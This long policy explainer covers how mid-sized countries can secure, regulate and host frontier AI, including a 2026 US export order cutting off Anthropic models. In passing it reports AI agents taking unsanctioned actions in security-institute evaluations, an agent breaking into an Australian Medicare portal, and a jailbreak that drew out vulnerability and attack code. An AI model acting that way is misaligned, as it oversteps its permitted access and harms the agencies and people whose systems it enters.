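# Frontier AI strategy for mid-sized countries: hosting research, making rules and shaping international agreements

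## What choices does a mid-sized country have in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models learn from broad data and can do many different tasks, so companies can build the same model into chatbots, programming tools, search engines and other products. A model's developer is the company or other body that trains it, as distinct from those who deploy or use it. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, but their models have users almost everywhere.

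A mid-sized country is an advanced or regionally important economy other than the United States and China. Much of the literature calls such countries "middle powers". Their governments have little say in how the leading developers train models, but they can attract some of the research, pay for a model of their own, negotiate for access to foreign ones, pass laws, test models, or bring other governments together.

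Lawmakers have tried to identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its frontier threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). These thresholds are easy to apply, but they stay fixed as frontier models advance, and a developer with better methods can get more capability from the same amount of computation.

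### What a frontier model takes

The most expensive input is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which analysts measure in chips, megawatts or total operations. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it, called inference, rises with each user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. It put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and cited projections of several billion within a few years. A small country has to spend as much on training as a large one, but its inference bill grows only with its own use.

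At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 103,000 two years earlier, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. This hardware needed about 1.9 gigawatts of electricity. All of New Zealand needs about 7 gigawatts, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI rents most of its hardware from cloud providers, so a developer can build frontier AI without owning chips if it finds a provider willing to lease them.

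Training also takes data. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Some projections suggest that the supply of human-written text will run out between 2026 and 2032, and developers have begun to buy licences from publishers. Careful data selection can partly make up for smaller scale. Stanford HAI points to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the American non-profit Ai2 that comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. But the gap is sizeable on some tests, such as a 2025 school mathematics contest on which Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%.

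Mid-sized countries are better supplied with researchers than with any other input to frontier AI. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, although the United States still has the largest number. The flow of these workers into the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The OECD-site essay counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates those countries' supply of researchers, because it includes a Canadian or French scientist who has worked in California for years.

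### Who has the inputs

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Older figures, which measured clusters of chips, put China at 15% and Europe at 5%. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* describes their role in AI clusters as marginal. Technology companies, most of them American, overtook the public laboratories.

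The amount of AI compute located in a country overstates how much that country controls. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies build abroad as well as at home. Google, for example, plans to invest $6.4 billion in German cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2029. Counts of data centres are even more misleading because they ignore size. By that measure, the United Kingdom, with 523, ranks ahead of China, with 449.

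A country also has to buy more computing power each year to keep its share of the world's supply. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If a country bought 1% of the world's new AI computing power this year and the same amount next year, its share of new purchases would fall to about 0.4%.

Money and models show a similar pattern, as these figures from Stanford HAI illustrate.

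| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1,953 | 50 |
| China | 12.4 | 161 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 172 | 1 |
| France | 4.4 | 84 | 1 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 79 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 59 | 5 |

The investment column counts only private financing rounds, so it understates China, where state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also leaves out what established conglomerates spend on their own laboratories. That probably explains part of South Korea's odd position, since LG's research arm alone released four notable models. "Notable" is also a looser term than "frontier". Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations, so a model can be included without being close to the best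 of its year.

A few mid-sized economies have parts of the AI supply chain that the United States and China lack. Taiwan's TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, and two of the three main makers of the fast memory these chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. American developers depend on these companies, which is one reason Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats full self-sufficiency as impossible even for the United States and China.

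### Which countries count as mid-sized

Definitions of a "middle power" in AI vary. Chatham House, a London think tank, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. This definition includes almost any state with a serious AI strategy.

In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht defines middle powers as advanced economies with some way to secure a niche or leverage. As shorthand, he suggests the G20 without the United States and China, though this leaves out Singapore, Switzerland and Norway, which are rich and active in AI but not G20 members. The version of *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) that the Foundation for American Innovation published instead describes middle powers as having "significant institutional and industrial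 capacity" but being unable to develop frontier AI themselves.

Schwab and colleagues include jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives them some leverage over how companies deploy models. Wealth is not a criterion, so their twenty cases include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as Japan, Germany and the European Union. This selection suits a study of law, because Kenyan and German legislators face the same difficulty in governing models trained abroad. It suits a study of industrial strategy less well, since Germany could pay for a large computing cluster and Kenya would struggle to.

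France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still classify both countries as lacking a frontier developer, because outside estimates put the companies' training compute below 10^26 operations as of July 2026.

Britain is a harder case. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that it had the use of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which owns the chips and ultimately decides what DeepMind builds and releases. The United Kingdom hosts frontier researchers but doesn't control a frontier developer, and Schwab and colleagues keep it in their sample.

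### Six roles for a state

A government can take one or more of six roles.

- A host of research attracts laboratories, scientists and data centres with grants, visas, cheap power or time on public computers. It hopes for skilled jobs, tax revenue and new companies, and for regular contact with the people who build the models.
- A builder of models pays for the training of a national model, alone or with partners, and may publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough compute can run without the developer's permission. It hopes for a system that suits its own languages and public services and that no foreign company or government can withdraw.
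- A buyer and bargaining partner acquires chips and access to models from abroad, and offers something scarce in return, such as components, energy, data or a large market. It hopes for a dependable supply of the best models without the cost of training them.
- A regulator passes binding rules, meaning legal duties with consequences for breach, as opposed to guidance, strategies and voluntary commitments. It hopes to protect its own residents and perhaps to set off a "Brussels effect", in which one jurisdiction's rules spread abroad because companies apply them everywhere or other legislatures copy them.
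- An evaluator tests what models can do and how they behave, including their dangerous capabilities, usually through an AI security institute, a government body for this work that in many countries began as an "AI safety institute". It hopes for early warning and for a hearing with developers, above all where it has pre-release access, a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it.
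- A convener or broker hosts summits, drafts common texts and assembles coalitions. It hopes to shape international rules that it could never impose alone.

Most governments combine several of these choices. The United Kingdom courts investment, and its AI Opportunities Action Plan prompted commitments of more than £14 billion, according to Chatham House. It also runs an AI Security Institute, which disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action nineteen times across ten of its evaluation runs. Saudi Arabia both builds and buys AI, having set up a state-owned AI company and signed large deals with the United States.

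Governments often describe their plans as "sovereign AI", but definitions of the term differ. In the strict sense, it means models, data centres or skills that a state can use and control without another state's consent. Chatham House defines it more loosely, as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. Hardly any country meets the strict definition, but one with a good supply contract and a strong position in chip components might meet the looser one.

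Apart from choosing a role, a country has to decide how much dependence to accept. Chatham House lists four approaches: specialise, align, share or hedge. Specialising means concentrating on one segment of the supply chain until others cannot do without it, which would strengthen a buyer's bargaining position as much as a host's. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) prefers partnerships among countries with complementary strengths, which gives the convener more to do.

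### Three aims that governments confuse

These roles serve three aims. The first is prosperity, which includes income, jobs and better public services. The second is security at home, which includes protection against attacks, accidents and a sudden loss of access to AI. The third is influence over how developers elsewhere build models. Strategy papers tend not to separate these aims, although an option that serves one can fail to serve another.

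A data centre that an American company builds in a mid-sized country brings construction work, tax revenue and perhaps faster service for local firms. It does less to give the country control over data, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about this law even among US allies, including a warning in a Canadian government white paper of November 2025. The data centre also gives the host government no say in how anyone trains a model, unless the deal includes such a condition.

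A country may not need a domestic model to prosper. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they can lead. Some figures from Stanford HAI support this. Generative AI has reached 61% of the population in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, against 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th despite leading in investment and models. But widespread use does not guarantee higher incomes, and Stanford HAI describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as early and mixed.

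Security gives a country reasons both to buy foreign AI and to avoid depending on it. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues for buying the best foreign models, because attackers will have near-frontier systems through theft, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or open-weight releases, and a country defending itself with weaker AI would be dangerously exposed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) stresses that dependence exposes a country's economic, social and strategic systems to decisions made by others, though it also advises against autarky. A national model some way behind the frontier protects against a cut-off but does little against a well-equipped attacker. An imported frontier model offers a stronger defence, but the supplier can cut off access. The likelihood of a cut-off depends on how Washington and Beijing treat AI. If they come to treat it mainly as a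 weapon, Leicht expects them to share it only with a trusted circle, whereas if they treat it as an export like oil, a country with enough revenue can buy it.

Influence is the hardest aim to achieve with domestic tools. A model's dangerous capabilities arise in training, and every product that uses the model inherits them. A law that binds the hospital or bank deploying a model can reduce harm at home, but it doesn't change how the model is trained. Most existing law is of this kind. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A government that wants safer models from California or Hangzhou needs leverage over their developers, which could come from its market, its expertise in testing, a component the developers cannot replace, or other governments willing to act with it.

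## What must a national strategy secure first?

Whichever role a government chooses, it needs capable models for its own hospitals, tax offices and cyber defenders, and enough chips and electricity to run them. It also needs officials who understand the technology, legal powers to get information from companies, and a plan for serious incidents. Access to models is the hardest of these to secure at home, because the best ones come from foreign companies operating under foreign law. The United States showed in June 2026 that this supply can stop quickly.

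### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. US allies had some reason to feel well placed. Anthropic had recently announced that it would extend access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The order to cut off foreigners came less than two weeks later.

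The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 could go to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order also covered "deemed exports", in which a foreign national inside the United States receives controlled technology, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI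 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but it gave no reason for the order. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's version, in which Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.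 Whichever account is right, the order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he could change at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. The approved list favoured American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign Glasswing partners. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

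Other restrictions were less formal. In the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. In September the administration asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

### The case for importing, and the case against

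Leicht argues for importing frontier AI partly to defend against well-equipped attackers and partly for economic reasons. Leicht expects AI to make companies compete on smaller advantages, as in high-frequency trading, where firms already spend heavily to gain microseconds. Companies with slightly worse models would lose business to foreign rivals. Governments would struggle too, because citizens and companies with good AI can produce regulatory filings and legal challenges faster than officials can read them.

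Leicht objects to building a national model instead because such projects fail slowly. A minister who has put a few hundred million into one will hear that it is going well and keep waiting, year after year. Meanwhile, the government is tempted to protect its investment by steering public bodies and companies towards an inferior product. Leicht would give national developers limited support, provided it doesn't come at the expense of imports.

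*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, draws the opposite lesson from June. It argues that a country should care more about continuity than about a marginal advantage in capability, and that negotiated access to critical systems is a risk rather than a strategy. Which matters more depends on what the model is for. A benefits office can work with last year's model and may be better off with a system nobody can switch off, but a team defending a power grid may need a model as capable as the attackers'.

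Leicht has become more pessimistic about imports. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), he warned that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. Reed reports that he now thinks allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Even if they started at once, they would depend on imports until the first model was ready.

The United Arab Emirates deliberately gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for American models and investment. It became the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Chatham House regards this as alignment from a position of strength, since the country could offer capital, energy and a useful location. Its arrangement with OpenAI also includes nationwide chatbot access for residents. But the country has fewer options if American priorities change, and it may have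 to adopt American standards and forgo Chinese technology.

Nine days before the June order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that alignment with the United States does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. The order confirmed this by requiring licences for every destination, with no exception for Stargate partners such as the Emirates. Alignment gave the Emirates more computing power and closer ties with American companies, but no legal protection from a sudden decision in Washington. Few other countries have the capital and energy to obtain even those terms.

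### Trading data-centre capacity for access

Leicht identifies three risks for a country that imports AI. A supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version, ration capacity when computing power is short, or cut the country off altogether. Ordinary subscriptions don't protect against any of these, because the developer can change the terms. He therefore proposes "compute for access", in which a government offers a site for data centres in exchange for a long-term agreement on access to models for both the state and the private sector.

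Developers need speed most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, Leicht gives 18 to 24 months as a realistic benchmark for a large data centre. A country that could provide a gigawatt within one to two years would have good grounds to ask for access on equal terms. Developers also have political reasons to build abroad, such as local opposition to data centres in the United States. Forethought, a research group, adds that facilities abroad would improve a developer's bargaining position with its own government.

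The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, has worked out what Australia should ask for. United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends negotiating at three levels:

- From the US government, Australia would seek recognition as a trusted destination exempt from export controls on frontier models. The AUKUS defence pact offers a precedent, because the United States has accepted Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allows licence-free defence trade.
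- From developers, it would seek the same capabilities and release dates that American customers get, including on classified systems. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that commit each company to deploying AI in government, but none sets conditions for the wider market.
- From cloud companies, it would seek commitments on capacity, continuity and price in return for land, energy and stable planning approvals.

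Most existing deals fall well short of this. Leicht describes most Stargate projects as limited in scope and unable to supply a whole economy. Political agreements can also stall over unrelated issues. The US-UK technology deal depended on progress in other trade talks, which gave Washington a way to suspend it. The Sydney researchers therefore want Australia's version kept separate from other negotiations.

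The June order exposed a further weakness. A developer can promise capacity and fair prices, but it cannot promise to disobey its own government. Lutnick's letter applied to models wherever they ran, so a data centre in Melbourne would have had to stop running them, as would one in Virginia. An exemption from Washington would therefore protect against a cut-off better than a contract with the company. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* says Britain has reportedly been lobbying for a list of trusted countries. Australia may never get such terms, but it has reason to ask soon. The paper describes the present as a buyer's market and doubts that this will last once computing power runs short.

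### Several suppliers and an open-weight fallback

Using several suppliers is cheaper than a grand bargain and helps with most ordinary problems. A public agency can write its software so that one model can replace another, and it can refuse contracts that tie its data to one company's formats. Chatham House cites Japan, which combines American cloud services and models with domestic telecoms infrastructure and Japanese-language models for government. Using several suppliers requires skilled buyers and costs more to run than a single system, and governments on all sides may distrust a country that buys from everyone.

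In June an agency with replaceable models could have moved its work to Claude Opus 4.8 within hours, provided it knew which of its systems used Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to list such systems, because the model may be inside a sales platform or coding tool that nobody thinks of as AI. A second American supplier would have been less help to anyone who needed the best model, since OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. Buying from several American companies protects against a bad supplier, but all of them are subject to the US government.

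Open-weight models avoid that problem, because no government can recall a copy a country has already downloaded. But they trail the frontier, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also mentioned a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models generally, and a forecast that the gap could reach nine months.

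The gap may widen because Chinese developers rely on American technology. On 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that GLM-5.5, which Zhipu had expected to release that month, may slip into 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. American companies are also making it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. Beijing could cut off the supply of Chinese models for its own reasons, and Leicht doubts that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best work once other countries depended on it.

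In an interruption of 18 days, it matters little that the fallback models lag by six or seven months. A government could use them to keep translating documents, answering letters and writing code. It could also continue some security work, if Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. The fallback would be a poor substitute in a long cut-off, especially in cybersecurity, where Tom's Hardware finds the Chinese models particularly weak. The government would also need to have stored copies of tested models, staff who have used them, and machines to run them before the crisis.

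### What a country can bargain with

A country might also deter a cut-off by controlling something the United States needs. Winter-Levy considers such "chokepoints" valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. Negotiations between the United States and the Netherlands over lithography machines provide some evidence on whether chokepoints work.

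The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for older immersion machines, and from 2022 to 2024 Washington pressed the Dutch government to stop their sale to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with former officials from both sides. The Dutch appeared to do well. They reached a deal in January 2023 but imposed controls only in June, and ASML kept shipping under licence for months afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

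The interviews point to a different explanation. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans noticed the scale of the shipments. Washington could also have claimed jurisdiction over the machines from the start, under a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. Former US officials said they had held back out of respect for the alliance, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML depends on American parts, including a light source built in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would have wrecked ASML's business as well as the American supply of chips.

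Dylan draws three conditions for a credible threat from this case. The stronger country must have no easy substitute, the threat must hurt it more than the country making the threat, and the threatening country must be able to endure retaliation, which could extend to finance or defence. This is a single case, told partly from memory, and the Dutch were protecting sales to China rather than demanding access to AI. Still, ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as any mid-sized country has, so the result is discouraging for countries with weaker ones.

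South Korea's memory chips come closest, since American developers could not quickly replace both SK Hynix and Samsung. But an embargo would hurt two of the country's most important companies, and South Korea relies on the United States for its defence. Its government is also seeking leverage by aligning with Washington, according to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026). A total embargo is therefore hard to believe. More plausibly, South Korea could guarantee deliveries during a shortage in return for guaranteed access to models.

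Energy is easier to withhold, provided the country does so early. If Norway, Canada or Australia refuses permission for a new data centre, it loses some investment and jobs. Cutting power to an existing one would do the country far more damage, because it would break contracts and frighten off other investors. Neither threat is very strong on its own, since a developer that Norway turns away can go to Canada or the Gulf. A country's advantage is that it can offer power sooner than its competitors, and that advantage shrinks as they build.

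Refined minerals are scarcer than ore. The United States imports all of its supply of 12 critical minerals and more than half of its supply of another 28. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces 98% of the world's gallium, according to the United States Studies Centre. Australia can therefore offer a valuable supply from outside China, but a threat to withhold it would carry little weight. Chinese producers can push prices below what rival refineries need to survive, so an Australian refinery that stopped selling to American buyers might lose the customers that keep it open.

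Data and market access are even weaker as threats, although they help in negotiation. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, cites the writer Judith Dada's list of national assets, which includes Germany's industrial data. A government can refuse developers new access to factory or health records, but it cannot take back what they have already used, and its own companies would go without models suited to their work. A country that bans American AI cuts itself off from the models it fears losing. It would do itself less harm by moving public contracts from one supplier to another, or by coordinating its purchases with other countries, as Brookings suggests. Forethought points out that developers also lose more from a cut-off when a country uses their models heavily. But the country loses more too, and the US government may make the decision even though the company would lose the revenue.

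The Sydney researchers argue that a close ally should not use threats at all. Australia's assets are valuable because the United States trusts it, they say, and threatening to withhold them would destroy that trust. They want Australia instead to become so useful that Washington wants it to have good AI. They point to a White House meeting in October 2025, where the two governments announced plans for a technology deal alongside a minerals framework and renewed defence commitments. Australia's signals intelligence agency also negotiated access to the restricted Mythos model, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*.

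The June order is some evidence against this view, because it applied to Australia despite decades of close alliance. Usefulness may help a country regain access rather than keep it, though the American organisations regained access first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* takes a position between the two views, advising leaders to preserve chokepoints within alliances as a deterrent and not to use them routinely. Dada's proposal to combine several countries' assets would make retaliation easier to bear, but the governments would have to agree on when to use those assets.

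### Computing power, staff and legal powers at home

A country does not need to own every data centre it uses. For most work, the Sydney researchers recommend whatever computing is cheapest and most dependable, whether Australian or American. They would reserve domestic capacity for sensitive government and commercial systems. Domestic location alone gives a country limited control. Amazon's cloud division will run Australia's A$2 billion Top Secret computing platform, which the government expects to open in 2027. There is no alternative at that level of classification. Even an Australian operator would need American-designed chips, although it could keep using those already installed.

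A modest national reserve therefore makes more sense than trying to supply the whole economy. The state would choose which services must continue during a cut-off, estimate the chips and electricity they need, and keep that much capacity with an operator it can direct. Leicht likewise favours high-security infrastructure for national defence, because a country that ran everything on its own models and hardware in peacetime would go broke.

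Officials also need to know enough to judge what they are buying. Interviewees said the Dutch had a small group of officials in the lithography talks who could argue with the Americans on technical detail. A government buying AI needs similar people to test whether a fallback model works, notice when a supplier delivers a weaker version than it promised, and judge claims such as Anthropic's that a jailbreak was harmless. It can't rely on the companies for all of this expertise, because they have a stake in the conclusions.

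Expert staff can do little without information, and governments sometimes lack it even about companies on their own territory. The Dutch government was surprised by the extent of ASML's sales to China in 2023, although it had issued the licences. Foreign AI developers are harder to supervise. To regain its licence-free status, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and staff to work alongside its testers. Other governments got no such promises from that settlement, but they can ask for similar terms in a memorandum, make disclosure a condition of public contracts or data-centre permits, or require it by law. A memorandum is quickest, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

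### Preparing for incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made it public. A Business Standard report describes it as one of the first known cases of a rogue AI agent hacking a public agency.

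The delay of about three months suggests that the portal's operators either missed the intrusion or did not recognise it as one. Public agencies need records of who has entered their systems and staff to examine those records. They will still miss some intrusions, because an AI agent's requests may look like any other visitor's. The developer can see more, including the agent's instructions and the steps that led it to the site, so developers also have to monitor their own agents.

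A developer that finds such a breach has commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a government needs a law that requires developers to report it. The law has to specify what counts as an incident, how many hours or days the company has to report it, and to which office. It also has to cover developers with no presence in the country, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to an American company. Anthropic has promised to share misuse patterns quickly with the US government, but a health ministry elsewhere would depend on Washington to pass the warning on.

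The report must then reach an office that can act on it. That office needs authority to take a portal offline, technical staff to establish what the agent copied, and a direct contact at the developer, which can stop the agent. Australia was poorly placed for this in June. Its first memorandum with an AI developer was with Anthropic, and as of August the Sydney researchers were still urging it to reach agreements with other developers.

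Chatham House draws similar lessons from earlier cyberattacks. In 2017 a malicious program disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. Chatham House concludes that governments need technical authority, trusted information and private channels to companies and other states. Several countries already share information about AI risks through a loose network of institutions, but its members did not design it for political decisions in a crisis. Chatham House proposes adding cross-border response teams, and suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places for emergency talks if talks between the United States and China stall.

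## Can a mid-sized country host frontier research, and what does it gain?

A country that buys most of its AI abroad may still want to host some of the research. Governments often call this becoming a "research hub", a label that covers five things: a domestic company that trains its own models, a foreign company's laboratory, data centres for foreign developers, a state-funded model, and an AI safety research centre. Their costs range from tens of millions of dollars to more than ten billion, and the host's say over what the researchers build also varies widely.

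### Domestic developers in France and Canada

Three researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. No European technology company had completed a larger equity round, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The company has more than 125 large corporate customers and expects annual recurring revenue above $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Its owners come from several countries. Samsung led the latest round, and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for an 11% stake in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). France's public investment bank, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Nvidia and several American funds also invested in the latest round.

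Mistral trained its newest model, Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The model has a trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them at a time. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, gave the October preview 38 points on its general index, the best result for any model outside the United States and China. But at least five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. One of the five, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is about the same size as Large 4 and cost $0.13 per test task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at list price.

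Large 4 did best in cybersecurity. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero because they declined the tasks. On the other two tests in the cyber index, Large 4 scored 51% and 16%, well behind Astra's 63% and 37%. Astra is probably the more capable model, but security teams can't use it for tasks it declines.

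Canada's developer is Cohere, a Toronto company with more than 800 staff that sells to businesses and governments rather than consumers. On 29 October 2026 the government committed up to C$1.6 billion (a little over US$1 billion) to it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) presents the commitment as a commercial investment alongside private backers. The money is part of a round in which Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, led by Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets. Cohere reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, and Cohere (2026) claims 300 customers and growth of 165% over the year to September 2026. These are the company's own figures, and strong sales to banks and ministries don't show how close its models are to the frontier.

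Germany's experience with Aleph Alpha shows how a country can lose its national champion in frontier AI. The company stepped back from frontier models to sell software that helps organisations use AI, and its latest public accounts, for 2023, show revenue of less than €1 million (Marchandon, *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*). In September 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Germany will keep a research office in Heidelberg and a share in a larger company, but it no longer has a frontier developer of its own.

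### Google DeepMind in London

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. The laboratory now helps build Google's Gemini models, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Because Alphabet funds the laboratory, it costs Britain far less than a national developer of similar size would.

Epoch AI credits DeepMind with computing power equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, more than a hundred times the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4, even allowing for Mistral's newer chips. Chatham House treats DeepMind's sale to Google as a loss for Britain, which nurtured the company but could not keep it, and argues that a single British-founded frontier laboratory could transform the country's prospects. But an independent DeepMind would have had to obtain that computing power without Google's money, and might now be nearer to Mistral's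 size.

### Data centres for foreign developers

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious hosting plan of any mid-sized country. Its Stargate site in Abu Dhabi is planned to have one gigawatt of capacity, and the country has promised to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. France is building a large AI campus with Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund owned by Abu Dhabi. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a Stargate project near Narvik, Norway, which the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker would build and own. They planned an initial 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

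Even one site is expensive. Schwarz Group is spending between €11 billion and €13 billion on a German campus for up to 100,000 AI chips, according to Marchandon. When a foreign developer or cloud company funds the site, the host country doesn't have to pay for it, though Chatham House calls the benefit only a "partial" gain in sovereignty.

### Models that the state pays for

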